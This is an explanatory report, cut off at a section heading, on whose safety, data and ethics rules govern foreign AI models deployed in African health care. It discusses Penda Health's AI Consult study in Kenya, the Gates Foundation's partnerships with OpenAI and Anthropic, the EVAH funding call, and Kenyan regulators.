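# Safety, data and ethics rules set by AI developers and funders for deployments in other countries

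## Whose rules apply when an AI system is deployed in another country?

Most countries use AI models that companies elsewhere have built. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call these countries "deployer states" and count perhaps two to four genuine "developer states", including the United States and China. There are so few largely because of cost. They conservatively estimate that a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost around $100 million to develop. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called *frontier developers*.

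When a clinic in Nairobi or a ministry in Kigali uses one of these models, two sets of rules apply at once. The first consists of the developer's terms of use and the conditions that a *funder* (a foundation, government or company that pays for the project) attaches to its money. The second consists of the laws of the *host country* (where people use the system, although its developer or funder is based elsewhere), which that country's public bodies enforce. The two sets differ in whom they bind and in the consequences of breaking them.

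### From the model's maker to the patient

A clinical officer at a chain of private clinics in an East African city might type up a child's visit in software that sends the notes to a language model running in another country. Clinical officers deliver most primary care in Kenya, after three years of study and a supervised year. Within seconds, the software shows a warning that the dose is too high for the child's weight. Software that advises a health worker on diagnosis, treatment or referral is called a *clinical decision support tool*. Half a dozen parties stand between the company that trained the model and the child's mother, and each has the power to make some of the decisions.

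The developer decides what the model will and will not answer, which customers may use it, and when to replace one version with another. It also decides where its computers are, which determines the *inference location*, the country where computers process the user's request. It knows little about the clinic, such as which drugs are on the shelf this week. The funder decides whether to pay and what it wants to see before paying again, and it has this influence for as long as the clinic needs the money.

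The *implementer* is the organisation that runs the tool locally, here the clinic chain. It has more practical control than its place in the chain of organisations suggests. It picks the model, writes the instructions sent to the model with every request, sets how serious a problem must be before a warning interrupts the clinician, and can switch the tool off.

The host country's own bodies also have authority over the tool. The ministry of health decides whether it may enter public clinics and which treatment guidelines it has to follow. A *host regulator* is a public body with legal power over the tool, its data or its use. Depending on the law, it may be able to license the software, inspect it or order it out of service. The data protection authority is the host regulator for personal information, so it deals with the notes that left the clinic. Research on people needs approval from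 an *ethics committee*, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), before it starts. The committee can refuse or ask for a better consent form, but it ordinarily has no say over a tool that a clinic uses if nobody is studying the results.

The clinical officer decides what to prescribe. The mother can refuse the treatment and may be able to refuse some uses of the child's records. But she has signed nothing with the developer or the funder, and usually cannot make either follow its own rules.

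*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health runs in its Nairobi clinics. OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who graded the clinicians' work, so one company was developer, funder and co-investigator. Penda built the tool with its electronic records vendor and designed it so that another model could easily replace OpenAI's, which weakens any one developer's influence over the clinics.

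In Kenya, the study had approval from the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and the ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa, a health charity. It also had a research licence from the National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation. The researchers excluded the 3,878 visits to the one Penda clinic in neighbouring Kiambu County because they had sought approval only for Nairobi County.

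### Two programmes that pair a developer with a funder

The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health, has partnered with two frontier developers on programmes of this sort. Its programme with OpenAI, Horizon 1000, dates from 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the partners commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. They want the tools to help health workers follow complicated guidelines and cut their paperwork.

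Bill Gates argues that the programme is needed because there are too few health workers. Rwanda has one for every 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four, and at the present pace of hiring and training the country would need 180 years to close the gap (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative*). By September, the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, had said the pilot would soon expand to other African countries, according to The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026). At the same time, the foundation pledged $1 billion for AI over two years, including about $400 million for health care.

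The Gates Foundation's partnership with Anthropic dates from 14 May 2026, according to NextBillion's *Anthropic, Gates Foundation Launch $200 Million Partnership for AI in Health* (2026). It is worth $200 million over four years in grants, technical support and credits for Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic says the partnership covers global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, in the United States as well as abroad, with the largest part going to health in low- and middle-income countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* puts it at four times the size of the OpenAI deal. That ratio is correct for the totals, but it is a poor guide to spending on clinics because the Anthropic money also has to cover vaccine research, farm advice and tutoring for American schoolchildren. Neither developer's announcement separates cash from credits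 and staff time.

### Safety, data and research ethics

A *safety evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model or tool causes or enables harm, and how often. Its results depend on which harms the testers look for. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa and a member of the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, separates *model risk* from *deployment risk*. Model risk comes from what a model can do wherever people use it, such as deceiving its users or helping with a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the language, institutions and people of a particular place. She argues that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm when it is deployed in a new place, because its surroundings have changed.

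With the clinic tool, harm is much more likely to come from a mistranslated symptom than from a bioweapon. When Penda audited an early version of AI Consult, its reviewers gave the lowest mark only to actively harmful advice, such as a treatment plan that did not suit local conditions. A developer in California would struggle to write those grading criteria without Kenyan clinicians.

Data rules determine what information the tool may collect, who may see it, how long anyone may keep it and which countries it may be sent to. Penda's clinic software, for example, sends the record so far to the model each time a clinician completes an important field and moves on, and Penda's managers could inspect the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 such calls a day.

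Research ethics rules protect people who are being studied, not people who are only being treated, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Penda had run an earlier version of the AI system since February 2024. In January 2025 it gave a new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians as part of its normal quality work. Penda and OpenAI's joint study of that rollout was research and went to an ethics committee. The committee ruled that patients need not sign anything beyond Penda's general consent form, because the study did not change their care and used only routine records without names.

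In about 22% of the otherwise eligible visits, the patient had not agreed to that form, and the researchers excluded those visits from the analysis. The tool may well have run during them anyway. Consent to research covered the later use of the records, so a patient who withheld it did not opt out of being seen by a clinician using an AI model.

### How an outside rule reaches the clinic

A company in San Francisco has no legal authority over a clinic in Kenya or Rwanda, but its rules can still apply there, most plainly through contracts. Anyone who builds on OpenAI's models must follow its *Usage policies* (2026). The version described here takes effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI forbids tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Customers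 who break the rules may lose access but can appeal, and OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some rules.

The imagined tool would probably comply with the policy, since a licensed clinical officer makes every decision. But OpenAI does not have to review it before it goes live. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2022 the company stopped requiring builders to wait for its approval. Two weeks later, it also stopped requiring them to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations instead.

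A grant agreement states what the implementer must test, report or publish, and the funder can stop paying if the implementer does not comply. When part of the grant is credits for the developer's own model, as in the Anthropic partnership, a clinic that accepts them presumably also accepts the developer's usage terms, and it cannot spend the credits on a competitor's model.

Tests and benchmarks also influence deployments, though nobody has to follow them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Once ministries and funders ask for a score, builders work towards what it measures and pay less attention to what it omits. Under the Gates partnership, Anthropic plans to create benchmarks and evaluation frameworks to show researchers, developers and governments how AI systems perform on health tasks. These would be useful to a ministry with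 no testing staff, which may have little else to go on, but they would also let a company that sells models help decide how models are measured.

Developers and funders also sign agreements with governments. Anthropic (2026) announced on 17 February that it has a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda's government covering health, education and the software teams of public institutions. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the memorandum as a framework for aligning the company's support with national development priorities. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) lists an agreement between the Gates Foundation and Rwanda's ICT minister, with up to $7.5 million over three years for a national AI Scaling Hub.

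Memoranda of this kind usually record intentions that no court will enforce. They matter because an understanding with a ministry can shape what every public clinic uses, while a contract with one clinic chain affects only that chain. They also bring in a government, which has more bargaining power than a clinic chain.

All of these routes depend on someone's agreement, or at least on their choice to take a test seriously, but the host country's law binds everyone within its reach, including people who have agreed to nothing. OpenAI tells its customers that its own rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

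Hacker and colleagues point out that a country may write laws that cover foreign companies, as the European Union did in its AI Act and its data protection regulation, but that a small state can seldom reach the people responsible or the company's assets. They therefore think such states can more easily enforce their rules on local deployers, and recommend that states cooperate to influence developers. A local clinic chain, for example, must comply with both the developer's contract and the host country's law, while the company that could repair the model may be beyond the regulator's reach.

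### Duplication, gap and contradiction

Different people write the two sets of rules, usually without consulting each other, and the sets can fit together badly in three ways.

Two bodies may review the same project. Suppose an American university joins a study of an AI tool at a clinic abroad. The university's institutional review board (IRB) and the host country's ethics committee read the same protocol and ask for different wording in the consent form, and the clinic has to wait for both. The second review can still be useful, since a local committee may know that patients there rarely feel free to refuse a clinician. Regulators can reduce duplicate work through *regulatory reliance*, in which one regulator uses another's assessment but keeps the final decision.

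Checks can be missed when each side assumes the other has done them. The developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities, but its terms leave responsibility for medical use to the professional. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for makers of language models to shift liability to users. The regulator assumes that a well-known company has done the testing. As a result, the tool may never be tested on notes in Kinyarwanda, the language most Rwandans speak.

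Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel's example of machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides", and says safety evaluations of frontier models rarely catch dangerous errors like this because testers seldom include the languages concerned. A local researcher who wanted to test those languages might hesitate because OpenAI's terms ban "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, yet elsewhere permit "model evaluation and benchmarking".

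Two rules contradict each other when obeying one breaks the other. Suppose the grant requires the clinic to send visit records to auditors at the funder's headquarters, so that they can check the tool's advice, but the host country forbids health records to leave its territory. The clinic cannot comply with both the grant and the law. Rules that tie data to a territory also exist in richer countries. Hacker and colleagues describe a draft European certification scheme for cloud services whose highest level required local data and a headquarters in the EU, a demand the drafters have since weakened.

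Sometimes the conflict can be avoided, for instance if the auditors work on a computer inside the host country. Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* reports the foundation's view that countries and communities should decide how data is managed and protected, which would favour the host country. A clinic manager with a grant would still have to read the audit clause in the agreement.

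## What do developers and funders require of projects abroad?

A developer's published rules mostly cover its model and its customers' conduct, while a funder's rules cover the project, including who leads it, where the money goes and which approvals it needs before it starts. A clinic in Kigali that builds on a foreign model with a foreign grant will therefore find almost nothing about Rwanda in the developer's rules, but a good deal about institutions in its region in the funder's. The most detailed funder rules apply to studies of AI tools, whereas the programmes that put such tools into clinics have published very few conditions.

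### What developers check, and what they leave to the customer

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangers they will test a new model for and the safeguards they will add if it proves dangerous. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The main dangers are help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. These are model risks in Orembo's sense, so a developer can test for them in its own offices. Customers are mostly responsible for testing for deployment risk.

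OpenAI's usage rules apply more directly to clinical care, because they require a licensed professional's involvement in tailored medical advice. Who counts as licensed depends on the host country's law. A Kenyan clinical officer has a licence, but a community health worker, usually a local resident with a few weeks or months of training, often does not. The foundations discussed below are willing to fund studies of tools for these workers too. An implementer might satisfy OpenAI by having a nurse supervise, or it could ask for an exemption. Without an advance review, it has to judge for itself whether its arrangement meets the rule, and may learn that it was wrong only when OpenAI objects.

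Developers also choose which countries they serve and publish lists of them. A clinic in an unlisted country cannot sign up on the ordinary terms, even if its government approves of the tool.

### What the two programme announcements leave out

Horizon 1000's only firm target is 1,000 clinics. Its $50 million budget averages $50,000 a clinic, including the value of the technology and technical support. OpenAI says it will measure success by what "meaningfully improves care", but it specifies no outcome to measure, such as fewer wrong prescriptions, and no result that would lead the partners to stop the pilot. It also names no host regulator or ethics committee, and does not say in which country Rwandan patients' notes will be processed.

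The partners have reportedly made one promise that would give the host country a say. They say the tools will align with national clinical guidelines, according to Hall of Technologie's *Gates Foundation, OpenAI launch $50M AI health initiative targeting 1,000 clinics* (2026), a technology blog post. In Rwanda, that would tie the tools' advice to the health ministry's decisions.

How useful this is depends on how the builders do it. They could add the guidelines to the instructions sent with every request, and the model might still recommend something else. To find out how often this happens, somebody has to test the model on a large set of realistic cases, compare each answer with the guidelines, and repeat the test when the ministry changes its first-choice malaria drug or the developer replaces the model. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the blog post identifies who would do this work.

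The Gates Foundation's partnership with Anthropic covers more projects and has the same gaps. Anthropic plans to work with health ministries on using data to manage supplies, detect outbreaks and decide where to post staff. The plans for care are less definite, and the partners will "explore" how AI could support health workers and patients in diagnosis and treatment. Anthropic does not name a regulator or ethics committee, or say where the models will run, although the work with ministries depends on their health data. It says it intends to publish its thinking and decisions as the programme grows, so some of these details may yet appear.

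How a project's funding is split affects who makes the decisions. According to pharmaphorum's trade news report *Anthropic joins Gates Foundation on $200m health AI pledge*, Anthropic contributes technical staff and Claude credits, apparently worth about half of the total, while the Gates Foundation provides funding and helps direct where it goes. The report says the partners will make any resulting tools freely available. But a free tool that sends its questions to Claude still needs someone to pay for Claude, and the programme lasts four years, so a ministry adopting such a tool would want to know what Claude will cost afterwards.

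These omissions may mean little. Both announcements are short publicity texts, and companies seldom put the terms of a grant in a press release. The agreements behind them may well name an ethics committee and a data centre, and the host country's law applies whether or not anyone mentions it. But a patients' group in Kigali cannot hold the partners to terms it has never seen, and can only ask the ministry, which may have seen them.

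### Anthropic's memorandum with Rwanda

Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda's government is more specific about what Rwanda will get. Anthropic will support the Ministry of Health's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth. Government software teams will get training and credits to use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The memorandum also covers a 2025 education agreement that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for Rwandan educators and a Claude-based learning companion in eight African countries. Anthropic says this is its first multi-sector agreement of this kind with an African government.

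Anthropic and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation both emphasise Rwandan control. Anthropic writes of "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced", and the ministry of "strong country ownership". These claims have some basis, since by both accounts Anthropic's staff worked closely with the ministry to match the programmes to national needs. Rwanda therefore influenced the choice of projects before any tool arrived.

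Neither public account of the memorandum explains who would evaluate a health tool before it reaches public clinics, which government data the software teams may enter into Claude, who could suspend a project that went badly, or what happens when the credits end. If government teams spend three years building on one company's model, switching to another could be expensive, which would weaken the ministry's position in negotiating the renewal. The memorandum itself may address some of these questions.

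### The Evidence for AI in Health call

Three foundations have published far more detailed conditions. The Gates Foundation, the British health research charity Wellcome and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation are together putting $60 million over three years into the Evidence for AI in Health initiative (EVAH), according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. The initiative funds evaluations of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. Two research organisations run it for the foundations: the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi.

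The first call for proposals opened on 20 February 2026 and closed on 1 April. It covers clinical decision support tools for frontline workers in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. According to J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the foundations reason that most investment in building and evaluating AI takes place in rich countries, so tools often reach poorer ones late and without evidence that they work there. Governments then lack the information they need to decide which tools to adopt, according to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*.

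Applicants choose one of two pathways. Pathway A offers up to $1 million for a 3- to 12-month study of whether health workers use a tool early in its deployment, whether it fits their routine and whether it is safe. Pathway B offers up to $3 million for a 12- to 24-month study of a tool mature enough for researchers to measure its effect on patients' health or on the health system. A team cannot move from Pathway A to Pathway B within one grant, though it may be able to apply again in a later round. At the upper limit, a Pathway B study would cost as much as Horizon 1000 has to spend on 60 average clinics, so a careful trial is expensive compared with the deployment it examines.

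#### Who may lead, and where the money goes

Under the EVAH rule, the lead applicant must be legally registered and working in one of the three regions, and the person in charge of the project must be based there. The lead applicant receives the grant and is accountable for it. In global health research, a university in a rich country has often held the grant and paid local partners out of it, an arrangement that leaves those partners little power over the design. Under EVAH, by contrast, a foreign university can join, but an organisation in the region signs the contract.

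The rule concerns location, though, and barely addresses ownership. J-PAL's *EVAH Request for Proposals (RFP)* (2026), a set of answers to applicants' questions, confirms that private AI companies may lead and that a registered country office qualifies even if it is not legally separate from a headquarters elsewhere. A foreign company with a registered office in Nairobi and a project leader living there could therefore apply if it also had a clinical partner and people able to run a rigorous evaluation.

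J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* require at least 80% of a grant to go to organisations based in the three regions. On a $3 million grant, that leaves at most $600,000 for organisations elsewhere. Fees to vendors outside the regions count towards this remainder, so a clinic's payments to an American model developer would come out of the same money as the foreign university's salaries and travel. J-PAL allows rare exceptions for budgets that narrowly miss the 80%. Applicants may charge model use to the grant only as far as the study needs it.

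Since the funders count by region, the host country may receive less than the figure suggests. A South African organisation that also operates legally in Rwanda could lead a study there and keep much of the 80% in South Africa. The funders require at least one clinical implementation partner, an organisation that delivers care where the study takes place. This would normally bring some of the money to Rwanda, but the funders set no minimum amount.

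#### Which tools qualify

The EVAH funders exclude tools that patients use directly, chatbots that are not part of a health worker's routine, and dashboards for policymakers. They say the call focuses on decisions by frontline workers, and do not claim that tools for patients are too dangerous to study. The exclusion contrasts oddly with the Gates Foundation's other work. When OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, it noted that many people already use AI to manage their own care, and the foundation's partnership with Anthropic covers support for patients as well as health workers. Under EVAH, the foundation would not pay to evaluate a tool that patients use directly.

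The funders will not pay to train or fine-tune a model either. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as clinical notes in a local language. The grant can cover small adaptations the study needs, including localisation, but not improvements to the model. This reserves the money for producing evidence and stops a company from using a research grant to build its product.

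It also limits what a study can do about a bad result. Suppose a team in Rwanda finds that the tool works reliably in English but poorly in Kinyarwanda. The team can report this, change the instructions it sends to the model, or withdraw the tool. It cannot spend the grant on fixing the model, and if a frontier developer owns the model, only that developer could fix it. The developer may not be involved in the project. J-PAL told applicants that the company behind a tool need not join, as long as the team can buy access and get the data it needs for the evaluation.

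#### Proof before funding

Applicants have to show that their tool is past the proof-of-concept stage. J-PAL suggests evidence they can supply, such as a comparison with an accepted standard of diagnosis. They can report sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool correctly identifies as sick) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). They can also include tests in similar settings or populations and a description of the tool's known failures. All this has to fit in 300 words, with supporting documents attached. Applicants with little formal evidence must explain why and describe how they will monitor safety during the study.

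The earlier tests need not come from the country of the study. J-PAL accepts pilots, usability tests and results from simulated care, provided that applicants explain how they will adapt and monitor the tool in the new place. This is in slight tension with Wellcome's statement that local validation is crucial, but if a tool needed proof from Rwandan clinics before anyone would fund a study there, few tools would ever get one. However, the first patients in the study are then also the first local test, so the monitoring plan matters more than the past results.

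Wellcome also says that the initiative will give priority to tools trained on data that reflect the people they will serve. That is a sensible aim for software that reads chest X-rays, for example, because its builder knows which hospitals the images came from. It is much harder to apply to tools built on commercial language models, which J-PAL accepts, because their builders usually cannot inspect the training data. J-PAL warns that popular models may not fit a population's language, culture or law. It instead asks applicants to describe what they have done to adapt the model and to keep humans involved in its decisions, which they can answer from their own work.

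The funders also set conditions for the study, and these are strictest for Pathway B. A simple before-and-after comparison will generally not be enough. If clinics install a tool in June and see fewer severe malaria cases in September, the end of the rains may explain the drop, and only a comparison with similar clinics without the tool could separate the two causes. Pathway B applicants must calculate how many patients or clinics they need to detect an effect large enough to matter. Those planning randomised trials must not assume that every clinician will use the tool. Applicants also have to say how they will measure use, including how often health workers override the advice. Without this information, they could not tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice or from health workers ignoring it.

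#### Ethics approval and local law

Applicants can apply without ethics approval, but they need it, or a formal exemption, before the funder will sign the award agreement and before any research on people begins. They then submit the approvals, the approved research plan and the consent forms. This timing lets the ethics committee block a grant by refusing approval. It also means the team has to prepare the ethics application and answer the committee's questions before the money arrives, which is presumably easier for a large research institute than for a small clinic chain.

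The funders leave the content of the ethics rules mostly to local bodies. J-PAL does not prescribe a form of patient consent, but tells applicants to choose one that suits their study and local regulations and to have the ethics committees approve it. Applicants should also follow local ethics guidance and regulation on whether patients must know that their clinician is using AI. The funders' own policies on clinical trials still apply, so the committees cannot relax every requirement. A study with several institutions may need several committees, and the application form has room for four.

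Other protections are weaker. The funders encourage but do not require teams to check whether the tool works worse for some groups of patients and to involve communities in the project. They do not always require an independent committee to oversee safety during the study, and leave applicants to make the case for one in riskier studies. This flexibility suits small studies of low-risk tools, but if a tool recommends treatment for thousands of children, much of their protection would depend on how hard reviewers press applicants.

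All principal investigators must certify that they will follow local law, including any requirements for local ethics approval and government research permits. The team is also responsible for meeting national rules on digital health tools and medical devices (the next section describes who enforces them). The funders do not check the law for applicants. When one applicant asked about India's law on foreign contributions, which restricts who may receive money from abroad, J-PAL replied that funds could pass through an organisation that complies with the law, and that applicants were responsible for getting the arrangement right.

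The funders defer to the host country most clearly on data. Teams do not have to publish sensitive patient records or move research data out of the country where they carry out the study, though J-PAL may ask them for anonymised or restricted data where local law and the ethics committee allow it. These rules cover the study's own files, but not the notes that the tool can send out of the country to a foreign model on every visit. The application form covers a technology provider's handling of data in general terms, but has no question about where the model runs.

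The health ministry may lead a project or serve as the clinical partner, but a private clinic or a charity can do so instead. The only required letter of support comes from the clinical partner, when the lead applicant is not one itself. The ministry can provide an optional letter saying it is willing to review the results and consider adopting the tool if they are good. A team could therefore complete an excellent study, with every permit in order, without the ministry having agreed to review the results. Reviewers give weight to letters from partners, so a sensible applicant would ask the ministry for one.

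#### Terms, access and the right to publish

Each project will have one of the three foundations as its lead funder, and each foundation makes its own decisions. However, applicants must be able to accept the terms of all three, because they apply before they know which one might choose them. The foundations also reject proposals that cannot meet their policies on data sharing and "Global Access", their term for making the results of funded work available to the people it is meant to help. An organisation whose national law or university rules conflict with one foundation's terms therefore cannot get funding from the other two either. The funders will send further conditions specific to EVAH only to the applicants they select.

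According to J-PAL, the access rules let companies keep their intellectual property, withhold their code and sell the tool, as long as they do not unreasonably restrict access to its benefits. Companies should explain how their prices or licences will suit poorer countries. Wellcome promises that all findings from the initiative will be free to read online.

That promise depends on what researchers may publish, which a contract with a technology company can restrict. J-PAL therefore asks applicants whether any contract limits their freedom to analyse or report results, including the model's failures and differences in its effects between groups, and who imposed the limit. The question matters because a company that can block the publication of failures can make its tool look safer than it is. But the funders do not state that a restriction will disqualify a project. Applicants must also describe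 risks from their technology providers, such as an incentive to claim more for the tool than the evidence supports, or a contract that makes it hard to change supplier.

The Gates Foundation pays for deployments with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is also one of three funders deciding which tools deserve an independent evaluation. The request for proposals does not prevent it from being lead funder for a study of a tool built on one of its partners' models. Two other foundations and outside research organisations are also involved, which reduces the risk that this would affect the findings. Requiring Wellcome or the Novo Nordisk Foundation to be lead funder of such studies would reduce the risk further, with little downside.

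Penda Health's study of AI Consult took place before the EVAH call, but the tool would probably have qualified because clinicians already used it in routine work, J-PAL allows commercial models, and the team had its Kenyan approvals.

J-PAL's rules would have required more explanation of OpenAI's role as developer, funder and co-investigator. They let a developer join the evaluation team, and let one organisation both run a tool and evaluate it, if the proposal shows that the evaluation is independent and manages conflicts of interest. J-PAL suggests outside oversight or separate evaluation staff. Penda and OpenAI could still have worked together, but reviewers would have had good reason to ask why OpenAI, which sold the model, was choosing the graders.

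### Who writes, checks and enforces each rule

EVAH's conditions are strongest before anyone signs a grant agreement, because an applicant who fails one gets no money. After that, the consequences of a breach depend on the lead funder's grant terms. The table's last column shows whether each rule gives a decision to the host country or keeps it with the developer or funder.

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who checks it | What follows a breach | Who decides |
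|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe dangers before a model's release | The developer | Chiefly the developer | The developer may delay or restrict the model | Outside |
| Licensed professional involved in medical advice | OpenAI | OpenAI, by monitoring use | Loss of access, with a right to appeal | Outside, though host law defines who has a licence |
| Horizon 1000 tools align with national clinical guidelines | The programme's partners, as reported | Nobody named | Nothing announced | Host country writes the guidelines; the partners apply them |
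| Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic | Both parties | Nobody named | Nothing announced | Shared |
| Lead applicant in the region; 80% of funds to the regions | The three EVAH funders | Funders and J-PAL, from the application and budget | No funding, with rare exceptions on the 80% | Outside, but regional organisations run the project |
| Proof that the tool works | The three EVAH funders | Reviewers of the application | The application may go no further | Outside |
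| No direct-to-patient tools; no model training | The three EVAH funders | Reviewers of the application | Rejection, or refusal of the cost | Outside |
| Ethics approval before the award agreement | The three EVAH funders | Ethics committees, including local ones | No agreement and no research on people | Host country, alongside any foreign committee |
| Consent, and telling patients about AI | Host bodies, within funders' policies | Ethics committees | The committee can withhold approval | Mainly host country |
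| Compliance with local law and permits | The host country; EVAH adds a signed pledge | Host regulators | Penalties under local law | Host country |
| Research data may stay in the country | The three EVAH funders | Host regulators and ethics committees | Depends on local law | Host country |
| Acceptance of all three funders' terms and access policies | Each funder | Funders, before and after the award | Exclusion before the award; the lead funder's terms after it | Outside |
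| Disclosure of limits on publishing | The three EVAH funders | Reviewers of the application | No stated penalty | Outside |

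## What does the host country require, and which bodies check it?

The EVAH funders leave consent, research permits and device law to the host country, so a team expecting a grant must still find out which public bodies need to see its plans. The most information is available for Kenya, because Penda Health's study of AI Consult lists its approvals and the country's medicines regulator and Senate both took up AI in 2026. The bodies that approved Penda's study have established powers over research, but powers over the software itself are newer, and some exist only in a Bill that a Senate committee wants to drop.

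### Five approvals for one study

Korom and colleagues report that they obtained approval from or consulted five Kenyan bodies. They do not say what each body examined, but Kenyan law divides the work among them.

- The AMREF Health Africa Ethical and Scientific Review Committee reviews research plans, including the risks to the people studied and how they consent. Researchers need its approval, or that of another accredited committee, before they begin.
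- The National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation (NACOSTI) accredits such committees and licenses research under the Science, Technology and Innovation Act of 2013.
- The Ministry of Health sets national policy and standards under the constitution of 2010 and the Health Act of 2017. Its obvious concern with a tool like AI Consult is whether the advice follows Kenya's treatment guidelines, which Penda summarises in its instructions to the model.
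- The Digital Health Agency runs the national health information system under the Digital Health Act of 2023, so it has an interest in software that reads patients' records.
- Nairobi County has a say because the constitution makes primary care a job for Kenya's 47 counties.

The ethics approval seems to have come before the NACOSTI licence, which is the usual order. The ethics committee's reference number ends in 2024, and the licence includes "25". County permission applies only within that county, which is why the researchers left out Penda's clinic in Kiambu. A study in 1,000 Kenyan clinics might need agreement from dozens of counties, even if the ministry and the ethics committee each approved it only once.

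The ethics committee let Penda rely on its general consent form for patients, so they did not have to give explicit consent to the use of AI in their visits. Patients could withdraw their records from the study until 15 days after it ended. The researchers obtained written consent from clinicians for an anonymous survey about the tool, because Penda does not ordinarily run such surveys.

Penda's leaders trusted the tool enough to extend the pilot because they had audited the earlier version in 100 randomly chosen visits and because clinicians controlled every decision. If nobody had studied the rollout, Penda would not have needed approval from the ethics committee or NACOSTI.

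The researchers do not list approval from the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medicines and medical devices, or from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. Either may have been among the "other local stakeholders" they consulted. But none of the listed approvals is a decision that AI Consult was fit for clinical use, which is probably what a patient would care about most.

### What an ethics committee can see of an AI tool

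An ethics committee reviews a study's plan before the study begins. This suits a drug trial because the drug stays the same throughout, but AI Consult changed while clinicians were using it. During the first month, Penda adjusted the thresholds for warnings and stopped the tool from recommending tests its clinics did not offer. Engineers also rewrote code because responses had slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once.

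From March, managers coached clinicians on using the tool and showed each one how often they left a red warning unresolved at the end of a visit, compared with their colleagues. Penda had reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound, and worried that clinicians were ignoring good advice. A committee might still ask whether clinicians feel free to ignore a wrong warning when they know that managers count the ones they ignore. The published account of the ethics approval mentions none of these changes, so it is unclear whether the committee considered them.

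A committee therefore needs a rule for when a changed tool must come back for review. It could reasonably approve a range of adjustments in advance and require a new review for a new model or any change in what the tool may recommend. Reviewing every new sentence in the instructions would be unworkable, since Penda's team made hundreds of design decisions, but without any further review a team could replace the model halfway through.

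Delay also matters because developers replace models quickly. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini, and all three were out by the time the study appeared. If a committee takes six months, the model it approves may be old by the time applicants can start, which gives them a reason to describe the tool loosely so that the approval will cover its successor.

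Penda's approval is a single case, and the applicant had years of experience in clinical software and a frontier developer funding the study. It doesn't show how long committees in Kenya or elsewhere in Africa usually take, how many plans each member has to read, or how many members could judge a model's error rates. A university committee handling its first AI study could do much worse, or it could be more demanding because the proposal is unfamiliar.

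### The data protection office

The Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to AI Consult whether or not the tool is being studied. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces the Act, investigates complaints and can impose fines. The Act's rules on sending records abroad matter a great deal for AI Consult because it runs on a foreign model, but they are a separate topic.

Under Immaculate Kassait, whose six-year term is ending, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) handled over 13,000 complaints, issued 459 determinations and took 206 enforcement actions, according to Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*. Few complaints end in a formal ruling, but that alone does not show neglect, since an office can settle complaints or find them baseless. The ODPC's average fine in 2024 was about 522,000 shillings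 (roughly $4,000), which is noticeable for a single clinic but trivial for a frontier developer.

Justice Francis Andayi of the High Court has set aside the office's order that a Nairobi healthcare business pay 1.25 million shillings in compensation. He held that the Act expressly allows penalties, fines and correction orders but not compensation, and he objected to one commissioner investigating, prosecuting and deciding the same case. He left the underlying regulation in place for a later challenge, and earlier awards stand. If other judges follow him, the office could still fine a clinic whose AI tool leaked a patient's notes, but the patient would have to go to court for compensation.

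### The medicines regulator's rules for software

The Pharmacy and Poisons Board's guidelines on medical device software come closest to a check on the tool itself. According to an opinion article in The Standard (2026), the guidelines date from February 2026 and cover both software inside machines, such as the algorithms in an MRI scanner, and standalone programs with a medical purpose, in which the article includes clinical decision support systems. Registration lasts five years and costs from $250 for a low-risk product made in Kenya to $2,500 for a foreign product in the highest risk class, category IV.

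#### Risk classes

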